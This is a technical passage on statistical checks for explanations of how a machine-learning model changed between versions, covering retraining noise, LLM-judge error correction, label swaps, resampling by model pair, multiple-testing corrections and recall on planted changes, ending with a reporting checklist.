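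Several retrainings allow a simple significance test. Suppose the bank measures how far the new model's explanations are from the old model's. It then retrains the old model on the old data 19 times and measures the same distance for each copy. If the new data made no difference, the new model's distance would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it would be the largest 5% of the time. With $K$ retrainings, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$. Nineteen retrainings are easy for a credit model but take far too much compute for a large language model, though even one or two give a rough idea of the noise.

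The retraining has to vary whatever the real update varied. The copies need new starting weights if the bank trains its new model from scratch, but not if it continues training from the old weights. A logistic regression usually reaches the same answer from any seed, so changing only the seed would make the noise look like zero. The evaluator can instead resample the training data, drawing the same number of cases with replacement.

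### Why retraining alone changes a model

Training data determine a model's answers only where there are enough cases. Elsewhere, many different decision boundaries fit equally well, and which one the model learns depends on chance. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained groups of classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5%. The classifiers disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of validation cases, depending on the dataset. These percentages include every case where any classifier in the group disagreed with the rest, so two classifiers chosen at random would disagree less often.

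An evaluator could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the update. In their illustration of a method for locating these disagreements, a bank's classifier rejects a 38-year-old, but equally good classifiers disagree about applicants aged 38 to 40. If an update moved the age limit within that range, "the new model accepts applicants aged 38 to 40" would be a true explanation, but retraining on the old data might have moved the limit just as far. On the Boston housing data, one group of disagreements lay in high-crime areas, where the training set had few cases.

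Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested sources of randomness in training separately. They trained groups of 100 neural networks on the same data. In each of three groups, they varied only one source: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the *dropout* (the random switching-off of parts of a network during training). In a fourth group, they varied all three. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy within each group had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Yet for up to about half of the images, at least two of the nearly equally accurate networks disagreed.

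That last figure would be a poor baseline for a pair of models, because it grows with the number of networks. Two networks with 86.7% accuracy can disagree on at most 26.6% of cases, even if their mistakes never overlap. An evaluator should compare the old and new models' disagreement rate with the average rate for two retrained copies.

Explanations varied too. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input and measured how many of the most important features the two explanations shared. On the three datasets of numerical measurements, changing the starting weights generally reduced this overlap most. So when an update involves training from scratch, a different list of important features is weak evidence that the new data changed the model's reasons.

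Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks carried a high risk of severely raised blood sugar. They retrained their models as new batches of patients arrived, and 0% to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive versions. Pairs of models with nearly the best performance disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions on average. They may have disagreed this much partly because the task is hard (the average AUC was about 0.65), so many different models can perform equally well.

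An update that flips 5% of predictions in this setting may therefore change fewer predictions than choosing another equally good model would. Each version also had new data, so the flips don't measure noise alone, and the study did not measure explanations. Instability can also differ between groups. In the study, predictions flipped at least once for 4.2% of older participants and 1.3% of younger ones. A rule that the update mostly affects older children could be true of many pairs of versions, so the evaluator should compare each group with the same group in the null pairs.

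*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) suggests that such comparisons are also useful before an update, because disagreement among equally good models can help developers anticipate how many predictions later updates will change. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) warns that inconsistent interpretations from one version to the next can lead experts to distrust a model or even reject it. If this noise is ignored, they might do so over differences caused only by a random seed.

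### Mismatched pairs and label swaps

Some explanations are true of almost any update. "The new model gives shorter answers" fits many fine-tuned models, and a lenient judge may accept it for most of them. To detect such explanations, the evaluator also scores each one against a *mismatched pair*, a model pair that the explanation was not written for. If the score hardly falls, the explanation gives little information specific to the update it was meant to describe. This test uses the same logic as attaching the wrong adapter to check whether a description depends on the weights.

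With several model pairs, the evaluator can score every explanation on every pair and count how often an explanation scores highest on the pair it was written for. With ten pairs, guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The mismatched pairs should be similar to the correct one, such as other fine-tuned versions of the same original model, because almost any explanation can distinguish a model fine-tuned on cake baking from one fine-tuned on chess.

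Szablewski and colleagues applied the judge for each planted behaviour to models with a different behaviour, to measure how often the judges gave credit by mistake. For activation oracles, the estimated upper limit on false credit was between 2.7% and 6.4% at one layer and zero at another. Almost all of the false credit came from a single prompt about a dystopian future, which apparently led to descriptions that resembled a military theme.

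Sparse autoencoders did much worse on the same check. Only one of 12 planted models scored above the level that mismatched models reached by chance (0.062 against 0.057), and the researchers left this method out of their main results. Without the check, a reader might have taken 6% relevant features as a modest success. The chance level is uncertain, since each estimate of it came from only seven scores.

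A *label swap* exchanges "old" and "new" in the method's input. A correct explanation should reverse, so that "the new model is more cautious" becomes "the old model is more cautious". If it doesn't, the method may be relying on an assumption that newer models are more careful, or on the order in which it receives the responses.

For a score with a sign, the swap also measures the size of this bias. Suppose a judge's score for "the new model is more cautious" is +0.30 with the correct labels and −0.10 after the swap. Without bias, the second score would have been −0.30. Half the difference between the two scores, 0.20, is the estimated effect of the models, and half their sum, 0.10, is the effect of the labels or the order. Random swapping, which Kempf and colleagues use for response order, stops the bias from favouring one model but doesn't show how large it is. The swap can't measure bias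 in unsigned scores, such as the distance between two counterfactuals, because swapping the models doesn't change them.

Software engineers call this kind of test *metamorphic*. They use it when they don't know the right output but do know how it should respond to a particular change in the input. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, propose five relations that should hold between a single model's behaviour and its feature importances.

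### Checking an LLM judge against people

An LLM judge can miss a behaviour that is present or report one that is absent. Its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of responses with the behaviour that it marks correctly, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of responses without the behaviour that it marks correctly. To estimate both, the evaluator compares the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of the responses. The human labellers should not see the judge's verdict before they decide. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict, which the researchers acknowledge biases the labels towards the judge's.

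If the true rate of the behaviour is $\theta$, the judge will report a rate of

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of responses as having a behaviour. The true rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 59 have the behaviour, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 that don't have it. Almost half of the 100 flagged responses are false alarms, even though the judge classifies nearly 95% of all responses correctly. This judge overstates any true rate below one third, and it would report a rate of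 5% for a behaviour that never occurs.

The corrected rate also needs a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. If people labelled 100 responses with the behaviour and 100 without it, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%. Over 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so running the judge on more responses would hardly narrow the interval. Labelling 400 responses without the behaviour instead of 100 would reduce the margin of error from about 5 percentage points to 3. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the labels between the two groups.

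For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. Against 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers used these figures to correct rates across 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

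The correction fails when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also fails when $q_0 + q_1$ is close to 1, because the judge is then close to guessing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds the condition that the labelled sample be independent of the test set.

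Rare behaviours are the hardest to check with a judge. Kempf and colleagues' statement about harmful advice applied to 3.4% of prompts, and a judge that gave false verdicts on 5% of prompts could produce that frequency even if the statement applied to none. But the judge picked the right model in all 17 verdicts, whereas random errors would have split roughly evenly between the two models. The direction of the verdicts is therefore better evidence than their number, as long as the judge's errors don't favour one model.

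A judge's accuracy also depends on what it has to detect, so a single overall figure would hide differences between behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 responses per behaviour with known correct labels. It was right 99.2% of the time about false baking facts but only 88.6% of the time about a preference for Italian food, which is more subjective.

### When the judge treats the two models differently

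A change explanation is usually about a difference between two rates. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference shrinks but keeps its direction. If the error rates differ, the judge can show a difference where none exists. Suppose both models show a behaviour in 10% of responses and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the old model and 0.85 for the new one, perhaps because the new model writes longer responses. The measured rates will be 13.5% for the old model and 22.5% for the new one, an apparent rise of 9 points even though the true rate did not change.

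Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting both models' scores with the same judge sensitivity and specificity can make this worse. Fiedler adds these two rates and subtracts 1 to get $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 when judging answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 when judging answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A comparison that used shared error rates on these questions gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The evaluator should label responses from both models and estimate the judge's errors separately for each. This doubles the labelling, but the judge's errors on one model are a poor guide to its errors on the other.

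Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem when comparing kinds of prompt. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received neutral or insistent follow-ups. An automatic scorer with an overall F1 score of 0.916 found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after one insistent follow-up than after the neutral one. A separate rater scoring the same responses found a difference of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Because the rater was itself a language model, the experiment shows that scorers can disagree about a comparison but doesn't establish which one was right.

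Correcting the rates did not solve Crayton's problem. For another pair of follow-ups, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a wide interval from −14.6 to 19.7 because the error rates were estimated from only 48 responses per kind of prompt. The rater's own labels on 300 matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. When labels are scarce, labeling both models' responses to the same prompts and reporting the difference directly is better.

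Judges may also favour models from their own family. Crayton cites earlier studies that documented such self-preference, but recent evidence is thin. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge was slightly stricter with the model from its own vendor, by one item out of 14 (7.1 points). In Fiedler's results, Gemma 4 was much worse at judging biology answers from its relative Gemma 3 than answers from Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, which is related to neither model, showed nearly the same gap, so Gemma 3's answers were probably harder to judge regardless of the judge's family.

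Using two judges from different families helps control for favouritism towards a judge's own family. If the difference between the old and new models is the same with both judges, favouritism is unlikely to be the cause. The risk is greatest when only one of the compared models is from the judge's family. When Kempf and colleagues used a Gemini model to compare two Gemini releases, any family preference would probably have applied to both.

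### How many model pairs a result rests on

A thousand prompts on one model pair are still one pair. They can show precisely how those two models differ, which may be all the bank needs to know about its update. But they can't show how well the explanation method will work on the next update. If a method's score varies between pairs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ and between prompts with $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, its average over $K$ pairs with $n$ prompts each has a standard error of

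$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{K n}}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.15 between model pairs and 0.5 between prompts within a pair, testing 1,000 prompts on one pair gives a standard error of 0.15, almost all of it due to the choice of pair. An evaluator who ignored that part would report 0.016. Spreading the same 1,000 prompts over ten pairs lowers the true standard error to 0.05.

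To get a valid interval, the evaluator can resample by pair. This means drawing $K$ pairs at random with replacement, keeping all the prompts for each drawn pair, recalculating the average, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers in the same way because judgements about the same paper are related. With only a few pairs, the interval will usually be too narrow, and printing every pair's score is clearer.

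Having very few pairs also limits what a comparison of two methods can establish. If one method beats the other on all three pairs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. Five wins out of five give 0.0625, so it takes six out of six to get below 0.05.

The 61 models of Szablewski and colleagues cover three behaviours and two base models, so they are not 61 independent tests of a method. In the activation oracle results, an investigator made 240 guesses for each model, but all of them came from the same 20 context prompts, so each result rests on fewer than 240 independent observations. The researchers acknowledge that their intervals ignore this dependence, as well as the choice of the better of two layers, and they advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful.

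### Finding and testing many statements

Rules about classifiers, like written descriptions, need one dataset for finding them and another for testing them. Choices such as the layer, the threshold or the wording of the judge's instructions need a third, because trying ten settings on the test data and keeping the best one overstates the result. The sets should not share duplicates. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that about 36% of one public dataset they had trained on consisted of duplicates. Splitting such a dataset at random would put many of the same prompts in both the test set and the set used to find the statements.

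False statements can still pass by luck on new data. If 20 false statements each have a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of statements, so each needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Crayton used Holm's method to compare the scorer's false-positive rates, which ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Even the largest of the 15 differences was not significant after the correction.

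Both methods limit the chance that any false statement passes. For a long list that someone will check by hand, it may be enough to limit the share of false statements among those that pass, which the Benjamini–Hochberg method does. Suppose 10 of 40 statements are true and, without correction, each true statement has an 80% chance of passing and each false one has a 5% chance. About 8 true statements and 1.5 false ones would pass, so about 16% of the published list would be wrong.

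Correcting for multiple comparisons makes rare changes harder to confirm. At a threshold of 0.0025, a sign test needs at least ten verdicts, even if all are correct. A behaviour that separates the models on 1% of 500 prompts gives five verdicts, too few to pass. The statement about harmful advice would pass easily. For rare but serious behaviours, the evaluator should write more prompts that could trigger them rather than relax the threshold.

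### Counting missed changes

None of these checks shows what an explanation leaves out. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cover only the differences a method reports. To measure recall, the evaluator must plant several changes and count how many the method reports. If it reports 7 of 10, recall is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 89%. The planted changes should range from common to rare, at known expression rates, so the evaluator can see where detection begins to fail. Planting several in one model also tests whether the method misses a subtle change when an obvious one, such as shorter responses, is present. The evaluator should report the method's false statements alongside recall.

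Recall on planted changes can be used to estimate how many changes a method missed in a real update only if the real changes are as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose a method finds 70% of planted changes and reports 14 true changes in a real update. If it also finds 70% of the real changes, there are 20 in total and it missed 6. If it finds only 20% of them, there are 70 in total. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it contains only changes that someone thought to plant.

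Comparing two methods doesn't give a reliable count of missed changes either. Suppose one method finds 20 changes and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. If their findings were independent, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so both would have missed 5. But methods that read the same responses tend to miss the same changes, so the true number missed could be much higher. Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods, for example, missed the planted assumption about gender.

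### Reporting checklist

An evaluation of a change explanation should report:

1. The exact claim, the versions of both models, and the prompts or cases.
2. The method's score on null pairs, and whether they came from resampling one model or from retraining.
3. The score on mismatched pairs and the result of a label swap.
4. The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, the number of human labels, and both raw and corrected rates.
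5. The number of model pairs, behaviours and base models, with intervals from resampling by pair.
6. The data used for finding, tuning and testing, the number of statements tested, and the correction for multiple tests.
7. The number of changes planted and found, the expression rate of each, and the number of false statements.
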